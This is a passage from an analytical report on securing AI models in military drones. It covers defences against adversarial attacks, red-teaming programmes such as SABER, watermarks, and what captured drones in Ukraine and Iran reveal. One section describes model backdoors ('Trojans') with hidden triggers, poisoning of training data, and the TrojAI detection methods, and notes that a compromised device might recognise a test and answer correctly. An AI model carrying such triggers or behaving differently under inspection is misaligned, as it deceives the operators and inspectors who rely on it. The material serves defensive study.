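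The best rival defence tested against BMO stopped 22.32 per cent of attacks, but the comparison left out the obvious alternative of training a separate model for each device. The VeilNN paper included that alternative. As attacks grew stronger, the share that failed fell from 57 to 35 per cent with VeilNN and from 44 to 30 per cent with separately trained models. VeilNN therefore protects only modestly better than separate training, though it avoids training each model from scratch. More than half of the attacks succeeded against separately trained models, which confirms that models with different weights can still share weaknesses.

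BMO worked less well on harder tasks. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, 39 to 62 per cent of attacks failed, depending on the network. Both papers tested image classifiers with digitally altered pictures, so nobody yet knows how the methods would affect a detector used on painted lorries. BMO kept most of its effect when the researchers stored the weights as 16-bit numbers, but the drone stores them as 8-bit numbers, and the extra rounding might remove some of the differences between copies.

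### Why diversity wears out

The enemy learns more about the original model from each additional version it captures. If every drone has the original weights plus independent random changes, averaging the weights of n captured versions reduces those changes by a factor of √n. With 25 drones, the enemy's estimate of the original is five times closer than any single version. BMO's protection was much weaker against an attacker who knew the original, and the BMO paper warns of attackers who collect many devices to infer the original. VeilNN's rearranged layers would make simple averaging harder, but an enemy could instead look for a pattern that fools all the captured versions at once, which would probably fool many of the uncaptured ones.

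A developer might prefer a small number of separately trained models to millions of variants. Suppose a fleet uses ten models in equal numbers, and attacks on one never work on another. After n random captures, the enemy can expect to hold models that cover this share of the fleet:

1 − 0.9^n

This comes to 41 per cent after five captures, 65 per cent after ten and 88 per cent after twenty. Since attacks do transfer between models, the real figures would be worse.

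Oesch and colleagues expect the benefit of diversity to shrink in this way and recommend reporting results for different numbers of captured devices. Neither October paper reports these results, which are the most important missing data for a mass-produced drone.

Diversity also makes the fleet harder to manage. The developer has to test every version, since a few could be bad even if the average loss of accuracy is small, and the ground station needs a separate approved hash for each. Diversity doesn't help if the drones share a key or a software flaw. BMO seems worth testing on a fleet that rarely loses a device, because producing a version takes only one short calculation. If the enemy collects dozens of drones, the developer's time is probably better spent replacing the model often.

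### Approved models with hidden triggers

Even a flawless chip would run a sabotaged model. If the developer unknowingly signs a detector with a hidden backdoor, secure boot accepts the signature, attestation reports an approved hash and the memory checks find no alteration. The backdoor, also called a *model Trojan*, is in the model's weights instead of the chip's circuits. Like a hardware Trojan, it stays dormant until a trigger appears, in this case in the image. *Trojan force* (Sawers, 2026) gives the example of a system that classifies a soldier as a civilian whenever it detects a certain insignia.

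This can happen even when the developer is loyal. Many developers start from a public model, which may already contain a backdoor, or train on pictures they did not take. If a drone's recordings become training data, an enemy might even plant a trigger from a distance by controlling what the drone sees. A presentation from the US defence research agency DARPA, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), lists changing the environment to poison training data among the weak points of military AI.

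IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, studied this problem for several years in its TrojAI programme. Researchers built large sets of clean and sabotaged models and challenged outside teams to tell them apart. In the programme's final report, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describe two main methods:

- **Weight analysis** looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, when the inspector has similar models for comparison.
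- **Trigger inversion** works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It needs much more computation but was arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitions.

The drone's detector is relatively easy to inspect because it is small and its owner can compare it with earlier versions. Large language models are much harder to inspect, and Reese and colleagues call them a "security crisis". Methods that worked on one kind of AI often failed on another, so success with image classifiers does not guarantee success with detectors.

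Models can also develop triggers without sabotage. The report calls these "natural" Trojans and gives the example of a network that learns to recognise cows by the grass around them. A detector trained mostly on lorries on roads might similarly overlook one in a field. An enemy with a captured drone could discover this and park its lorries in fields. The model's owner would find no tampering to explain the failure.

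Removing a backdoor is harder than finding one. Reese and colleagues say that nobody can yet remove one completely, with certainty, and without damaging the model's normal performance. A developer who finds a trigger should therefore retrain from a trusted starting point if possible. Developers have to search for backdoors before signing the model, because the hardware will treat it as genuine afterward.

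After a model is released, the test pictures that reveal memory faults, called *canary inputs*, can also help detect backdoors. Oesch and colleagues consider them most useful when the backdoor is in an officially released model, which other checks accept. But a finite set of pictures may not include the trigger, and a compromised device might detect the test and answer correctly.

### Testing the whole weapon

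SABER aims to find such weaknesses by attacking complete systems in realistic conditions. In slides from March 2025, Bastian wrote that "operational AI red-teaming does not exist", meaning that no team was testing military AI by attacking it where soldiers use it. Bastian also acknowledged that nobody had demonstrated adversarial attacks on AI in those settings in practice. This fits RAND's experience with the Jeep, but SABER's team would combine physical tricks and AI attacks with hacking and electronic warfare, which may succeed where a printed pattern alone does not.

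The slides set out a 24-month plan with two nine-month exercises, one against a self-driving ground vehicle and the other against an autonomous drone. They score the attacking team with the formula

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, scaled for comparison, and the θ values are weights that add to 1. If an attack slows a vehicle from 20 to 5 kilometres an hour, P is 0.25. With T and C at 0.5 and equal weights, R is 2.4. The programme's goal is to raise R by 40 per cent over each exercise.

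The score needs careful weighting, because an attack that has no effect (P = 1) but is very quick and cheap (T and C at 0.1) would get 2.5, more than the attack that slowed the vehicle by three quarters. Giving P most of the weight would correct this. SABER measures how well a system performs under attack, not how easily someone can steal its model. A drone could do well in these exercises even if someone with the drone on a workbench could extract its model's weights.

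### Watermarks and fingerprints

A *watermark* is a hidden mark that lets an owner recognise a stolen model. The developer can embed it in the weights or train the model to give unusual answers to a few secret pictures. One mark shared by the whole fleet identifies the owner. To find out which drone a stolen model came from, the developer needs a different mark, or *fingerprint*, for each drone. A 21-bit fingerprint can number two million drones, although a practical one would need extra bits to stay readable after damage.

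A company can use a watermark to prove ownership in court, but that proof will not stop an enemy army from using the model. Fingerprints could still help investigators work out which copy was stolen. Suppose a unit shoots down an enemy drone and finds its own side's detector on board. If the fingerprint belongs to a drone lost in March, the enemy probably extracted the model from that drone, but if it belongs to one still in a contractor's warehouse, the model may have leaked from the contractor. The owner has to obtain the stolen copy to check its fingerprint, and may never get the chance if the enemy uses it only in a laboratory.

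The marks also have to survive changes to the model, which Oesch and colleagues say include further training, removal of unneeded weights, and training a new model on the old one's answers. An enemy with several copies can compare them to look for the fingerprints, which may be in the places where the copies differ. An enemy who then damages a fingerprint could make it point to the wrong drone. A model that responds to secret pictures has, in effect, a deliberate backdoor. An inspector looking for Trojans may flag the watermark, so the developer has to be able to tell a watermark from a Trojan.

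### Revoking a lost drone and replacing its model

*Revocation*, which makes the rest of the fleet stop trusting a device's keys and credentials, limits what the enemy can do next but cannot undo what the enemy has already gained:

| After revocation, the enemy cannot | The enemy still has |
|---|---|
| Obtain the next model through the captured drone | The extracted weights, or an imitation |
| Pass as a trusted member of the fleet | Recordings and mission data already decrypted |
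| Get new keys from the ground station | Patterns that fool the detector |

Revocation also takes time to spread. A drone that is out of radio contact may not receive the notice and will continue to trust the captured one. Giving every drone credentials that expire after each flight limits this problem, because the owner then only has to stop renewing the captured drone's. An unattended sensor that is rarely in contact needs credentials that last longer, which gives an enemy more time to misuse them.

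An owner whose model weights are stolen needs a new model. RAND's Zhang and colleagues tested preparing replacements in advance by dividing the training data, building a model from each part and keeping all but one in reserve, so that the owner could switch models after a theft. But each model then learns from less data. Under attack by someone who knew nothing about the model, three such models kept only 10 to 12 per cent accuracy, compared with 18 per cent for a single model trained on all the data. The single model kept 8 per cent even after its weights had leaked, so the owner would give up much of the protection before a theft for a small gain after one.

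Training a replacement on all the old data plus new pictures avoids this loss but takes longer. It may also leave the new detector with the old one's weaknesses, since most attacks in the VeilNN tests still worked on separately trained models. The developer should therefore build attacks on the lost detector and check how many fool the new one before sending it out.

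## What captured drones and lost aircraft show

Both sides in the war in Ukraine take apart each other's drones and publish some of what they find. These drones and the aircraft that the United States has lost in Iran are the nearest thing to a public test of hardware protection. The published findings contain much detail about chips, cameras and radios, but little about whether anyone has obtained an AI model.

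### Russian weapons with NVIDIA modules

Ukraine's military intelligence agency maintains a public database of foreign parts in Russian weapons. It has reported finding NVIDIA's Jetson Orin module in these three, among others:

| Weapon | Published | Parts found | Function inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2U attack drone | June 2025 | Jetson Orin, camera, laser rangefinder, 128-gigabyte drive, modem with a Ukrainian SIM card | Finding targets; navigating by stored terrain images |
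| Shahed-136 attack drone, MS series | June 2025 | Jetson Orin, infrared camera, Xilinx FPGA, jam-resistant satellite navigation | Recognising targets and steering the final approach |
| S-71 Monochrome cruise missile | August 2026 | Jetson Orin | AI of some kind |

The V2U drone's parts are much better established than its functions. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that Ukrainian intelligence identified two Russian and two Chinese companies involved in supplying and assembling the components. The agency only assumed that the drone compares camera pictures with stored terrain images. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that examiners found a drive but only suggested that it held those images.

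Accounts of the Shahed are less consistent. Litnarovych, in *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech*, lists 97 foreign-made parts, 65 of them from American manufacturers, and writes that the Jetson "is believed to enable" target recognition. A few days later, Khrystoforov (2025), in *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*, presented target recognition as an established capability. A list of parts is not enough to establish this, because the same module can run many different programs. Levytska (2026), in *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile*, reports that the agency wrote only that the S-71's module "may indicate" the use of AI.

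None of these reports establishes whether the Russian developers encrypted their models or whether Ukrainian engineers copied them. The module's security features are optional, so its presence doesn't show whether the developers used them. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* reports that NVIDIA called the modules consumer-grade products that are "not designed for military purposes" and said that many resellers offer used ones. The developers could still set up secure boot with their own keys on a used module if its previous owner had not burned the fuses.

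It is also unclear whether the Shahed's FPGA has the Starbleed flaw, because Litnarovych does not identify the chip's family. Since the chip processes signals, someone who read its bitstream might learn more about how the drone resists jamming than about how it recognises targets.

### What the V2U's software revealed

Ukrainian examiners have read at least some of the V2U's software. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military radio, said that captured drones contained names for several versions, including a courier drone that had not yet appeared (Hubina, *New AI-powered reconnaissance drone spotted on battlefield*, 2025). In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), Bondar attributes similar information to "recovered software" and adds that the V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, a publicly available object detector. Both accounts may be based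 on the same examination.

Neither finding required access to the model's weights. The version names could have come from an ordinary settings file, and the software libraries on the drive could have pointed to YOLOv5 even if the model file was encrypted. Bondar also writes that the drone recognises things by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". This is an odd description of YOLOv5, which normally labels each object. The description sounds more like an inference from the drones' behaviour than something learned by running the model.

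According to Beskrestnov, seven V2Us circled over the village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025 and then dived towards parked vehicles and people at a market. Long War Journal suggests that the AI may have been unable to distinguish civilian from military targets, or that its developers may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* noted in June 2025 that it was unclear what the developers had trained the drones to attack. Someone with a working copy of the model might have been able to find out, because they could have read its list of labels and tested it on pictures of civilian cars. Either nobody had such a copy at the time, or whoever had one said nothing publicly.

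The V2U has also changed quickly. Bondar reports that drones Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems, while those from October and November had no external communication system. Without a radio link, the drone has no communications for an enemy to jam, but its owner cannot send it a model key in flight or order it to erase its keys after capture. The key has to be on board at launch, and any erasure has to be automatic. The reconnaissance version lands by parachute, so the enemy could recover one undamaged, with power left in its batteries, if it comes down in the wrong place.

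Ukrainian engineers who wanted to measure the V2U's emissions could practise on an identical commercial module. Bondar identifies the Jetson's carrier board as a Leetop A603, which accepts the Orin NX and Orin Nano. Horvath and colleagues extracted the weights of single layers from an Orin Nano. However, Hubina identifies the board as an A203, so it is uncertain whether the V2U uses the module they tested.

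### The Hornet drone

The Hornet is an American-made attack drone that Ukraine uses against supply lorries up to 160 kilometres behind the front. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*, Russia has reverse-engineered the hardware but did not obtain the software that makes the drone effective. If this is right, the Hornet would be a rare public example of an enemy capturing an AI drone without obtaining its most important software.

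The evidence is thin. Euromaidan Press relays a report by Defense Express, a Ukrainian outlet. The article doesn't mention encryption or quote any Russian engineer who tried and failed to read the software. Its main point is that the Hornet's advantage lies in its software, so a copied airframe would be of limited use, which is plausible but not the result of an examination.

Encryption is only one possible reason why Russia might lack the software. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) describes a programmable self-destruct mode that varies with the drone's configuration. A Hornet that reaches its target explodes, and a crash may break the storage chip. Russia might also have the software and not say so. It has had time to try to extract it, since Shumlianskyi writes that Ukraine has flown Hornets since spring 2025 and that Russia has collected many remains.

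Russia learned a good deal from the wreckage even without the software. Kyiv Post reported that a Russian official had linked recovered fragments to the American company Swift Beat. Shumlianskyi draws on Russian analyses of the battery, cameras, warheads, antennas and radio bands. The Hornet's video link uses unusual frequencies, such as 2,000–2,300 and 3,300–3,800 MHz, which many drone detectors do not monitor. Svitlyk (2026), in *Weapons of Ukraine’s Victory*, reports that the maker of a Russian detector called Shadow has since updated it to pick up these signals.

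Encrypting the Hornet's software would not have prevented this, because an engineer can often work out a radio's frequency range from its chips and antennas, or by listening to it in flight. Svitlyk notes that the developer can change frequencies in the next production batch, and the detector's maker has to adapt again. Frequent changes protect this kind of secret better than a root of trust does.

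### Drones that damage the examiner's equipment

Some Ukrainian drones reportedly contain malware aimed at anyone who captures them. *Ukraine's Trojan Horse Drones* (McNabb, 2025) describes three types. The simplest burns out the USB port or damages other components when someone connects the drone to a computer. Another blocks new firmware, and the most advanced takes over a reused drone or reveals its new operator's location.

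There is very little evidence for these claims. McNabb draws on a Forbes article, which relied on a social media video and a Reddit post, according to Euromaidan Press' *Forbes*. dev.ua's *Russians complained that captured Ukrainian FPV drones contain computer viruses* traces the story to pro-Ukrainian users of X passing on complaints from Russian Telegram channels. Some Russian soldiers may well have had trouble with captured drones, but second-hand complaints aren't enough to establish what caused it or how many drones have such software.

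Blocking new firmware is technically plausible, because many chips have a setting that permanently disables reprogramming. Burning out a port is harder to explain with software alone, since something in the drone would have to supply a damaging voltage.

Even if the reports are accurate, the malware mainly discourages reuse of captured drones. dev.ua describes Russians reprogramming FPV drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, after jamming brought them down. A laboratory looking for an AI model could read the storage chip without starting the drone's software, so the malware would never run, but encryption would still protect the model file.

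Russian forces have reportedly used a cruder method. Khomenko writes in *Russia Booby-Traps Starlink Terminals on Drones to Block Ukrainian Intel Access* that Ukrainian military engineers found explosives wired to the satellite terminals of Molniya drones. The report comes from a Telegram channel about explosive ordnance disposal. An explosion can destroy a storage chip as well as the terminal, but a bomb disposal team may be able to disarm the trap. A false alarm is also far more serious than it is with key erasure, because it could kill one of the owner's technicians.

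### Aircraft and munitions lost in Iran

In December 2011, Iran displayed an almost intact RQ-170, an American stealth reconnaissance drone. Iran said it had taken control of the aircraft electronically, while American officials blamed a malfunction. Iran later broadcast video that it said came from the drone's memory, and in 2014 it presented what it called a copy. Foreign analysts suspected the copy was a mock-up, but in 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone with a similar shape.

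Anyone who has an aircraft can measure its shape and analyse its materials, and cryptography cannot prevent that, so a flying lookalike of the RQ-170 does not show that Iran read the original's software. The video would be more significant if it were genuine. It could mean that the drone stored some recordings unencrypted, that Iran extracted a key, or that the video came from somewhere else. The public evidence does not show which explanation is correct.

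General Dynamics Mission Systems lists American losses in Iran up to April 2026: an F-15E fighter, an A-10 attack aircraft and two MC-130J transports that US forces deliberately destroyed, and damage to several helicopters. It also cites "credible reports" that Iran recovered unexploded precision munitions, including small-diameter bombs. The company cites only "publicly available sources" for the aircraft losses, and its article promotes anti-tamper products from Idaho Scientific, which it now owns. The munitions claim in particular needs independent confirmation. The article contains no evidence that Iran has extracted software, keys or models from this equipment.

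If the account is accurate, American forces could destroy the transports because they were still beside the aircraft. That is not an option for a drone that comes down behind enemy lines. Even with the transports, erasing the keys first would make sense, because fire and explosives may leave individual chips readable. The crew of a fighter that has been hit, however, may have only seconds, so erasure would have to be automatic or take a single action.

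Guided bombs commonly use a battery that lasts only minutes once activated, so an unexploded bomb is in much the same state as the reconnaissance drone that lay in a field with a dead battery. Any protection the bomb still has must work without its main battery.

### Should cheap drones have anti-tamper hardware?

General Dynamics Mission Systems concludes that secure design should be mandatory in every American programme of record (a weapons programme with its own line in the defence budget). It wants anti-tamper measures budgeted from the first day and "no more waivers for security". The company would profit from such a rule, but its argument has some merit. Adding a root of trust to a finished design is difficult, and programme managers who are short of money have an obvious reason to ask for a waiver.

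The alternative is to accept that the enemy will capture drones, and to make them cheaply and change their design often. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* argues that advantage increasingly depends on being able to keep improving a weapon after it enters combat. That argument is about production and isn't a case against anti-tamper hardware, but a manufacturer who accepts it may prefer to spend money on the next version rather than on protecting the last one.

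The Molniya shows why that can be reasonable. Bondar puts the initial price of this Russian attack drone at around $300, compared with about $50,000 for the more sophisticated Lancet. In September 2025, Russia reportedly launched 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets. A hypothetical $100 security chip would add a third to the price of the basic Molniya but only 0.2 per cent to the Lancet's. The Molniya also has less to protect. An enemy would gain little by stealing its guidance software, which follows a high-contrast moving object that the operator has selected, without identifying it.

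The disagreement is largely about how long stolen information stays useful. General Dynamics Mission Systems has in mind decades of investment and enemy copies that gradually improve. Relying on updates assumes that a stolen model will soon be out of date. To compare the two, suppose an enemy captures a drone on the day a new model enters service and needs D days to find a pattern that fools it. If the developer replaces the model every R days, the enemy has a working pattern for this share of the time:

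(R − D) / R

If D is larger than R, the share is zero.

| Model replaced every | Enemy needs 20 days | Enemy needs 50 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0% | 0% |
| 60 days | 67% | 17% |
| 5 years | 99% | 97% |

An extra month of protection helps a lot if a drone's AI model changes every two months. It doesn't help if the drone is updated every two weeks, and it hardly helps a missile that keeps the same model for five years.

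The calculation overstates the benefit of frequent updates, because a pattern that fools the old model may also fool the new one. Some of the information in a model also stays useful after the model is replaced. According to Bondar, the Lancet's developer has reportedly trained it to hit vulnerable points on particular vehicles. A copy of the model might reveal which points it aims at, and an army cannot redesign its vehicles every two months. Stored maps, however, may lose much of their value after the flight. Russia's Tyuvik attack drone reportedly uses preloaded map data too, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

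The price of a drone is a poor guide to the value of its software. CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies are developing AI software for use on various platforms, so an enemy might extract a model from a cheap drone and use it to study a more expensive one. Bondar infers that the Lancet uses the same software as its manufacturer's civilian drones, partly because an operator called the Lancet's AI "Ira" and the civilian product is called IRRA. If that is right, anti-tamper hardware in the Lancet would not stop an enemy from buying a civilian drone and examining its software.

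Frequent updates also create a new target. Bondar describes Mushtra-E, a Russian system that retrains drones' neural networks on pictures from their own flights and has a version for field units. Its developer, Kronshtadt, has overpromised before, so the system may not work as advertised. But any army that retrains models near the front needs a station there with training pictures, unencrypted models and a way to approve new ones. If the station holds a signing key that the whole fleet accepts, losing the station would be much worse than losing a drone. Sending new models to a protected site for signing would keep the key away from the front but slow updates.

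Requiring tamper sensors in every $300 drone would be hard to justify. There is much less excuse for leaving a Jetson module unencrypted, because its price already includes secure boot and key storage, and what remains is mostly engineering work. Combining encryption with frequent retraining, as some Ukrainian firms do, seems the sensible course for most AI drones.

### Why public cases give no success rate

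Nobody can calculate from public cases how often hardware protection works, because successful extractions may go unpublished. For example, if Ukrainian engineers tried to extract 100 Russian AI models and published one success, outsiders couldn't tell whether they had succeeded once or 60 times.

A side that extracts a model has good reason to keep it secret. If Russia learned that Ukraine had the V2U's weights, it could replace the model and fix the weakness that exposed it. Ukraine would also have reason to hide a failed attempt, because Russia could learn from it which protection to use more widely.

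Ukraine publishes lists of parts because, Levytska reports, its intelligence agency wants to help the country and its partners identify critical foreign technology and block its supply to Russia. An account of how someone read a model would not help with that. Reporting on Ukraine's own weapons is also selective. Shumlianskyi used Russian analyses and open sources for the Hornet article to avoid giving Russia additional information.

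The strike drone that hit Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 is the clearest exception, since Ukrainian experts disclosed what they read from its unencrypted module. But easy cases like this are probably more likely to become public, because describing them reveals no secret technique. A laboratory that had extracted a key by measuring a chip's power use would have much more to lose by disclosing it.

Battlefield results are ambiguous too. If a detector suddenly starts to miss more vehicles, the enemy may have a copy of the model, but better camouflage netting or the first snow could also be the cause. A military with good records could calculate how often its engineers defeat the protection on captured enemy equipment, but it would still not know how well the enemy's engineers were doing against its own equipment.
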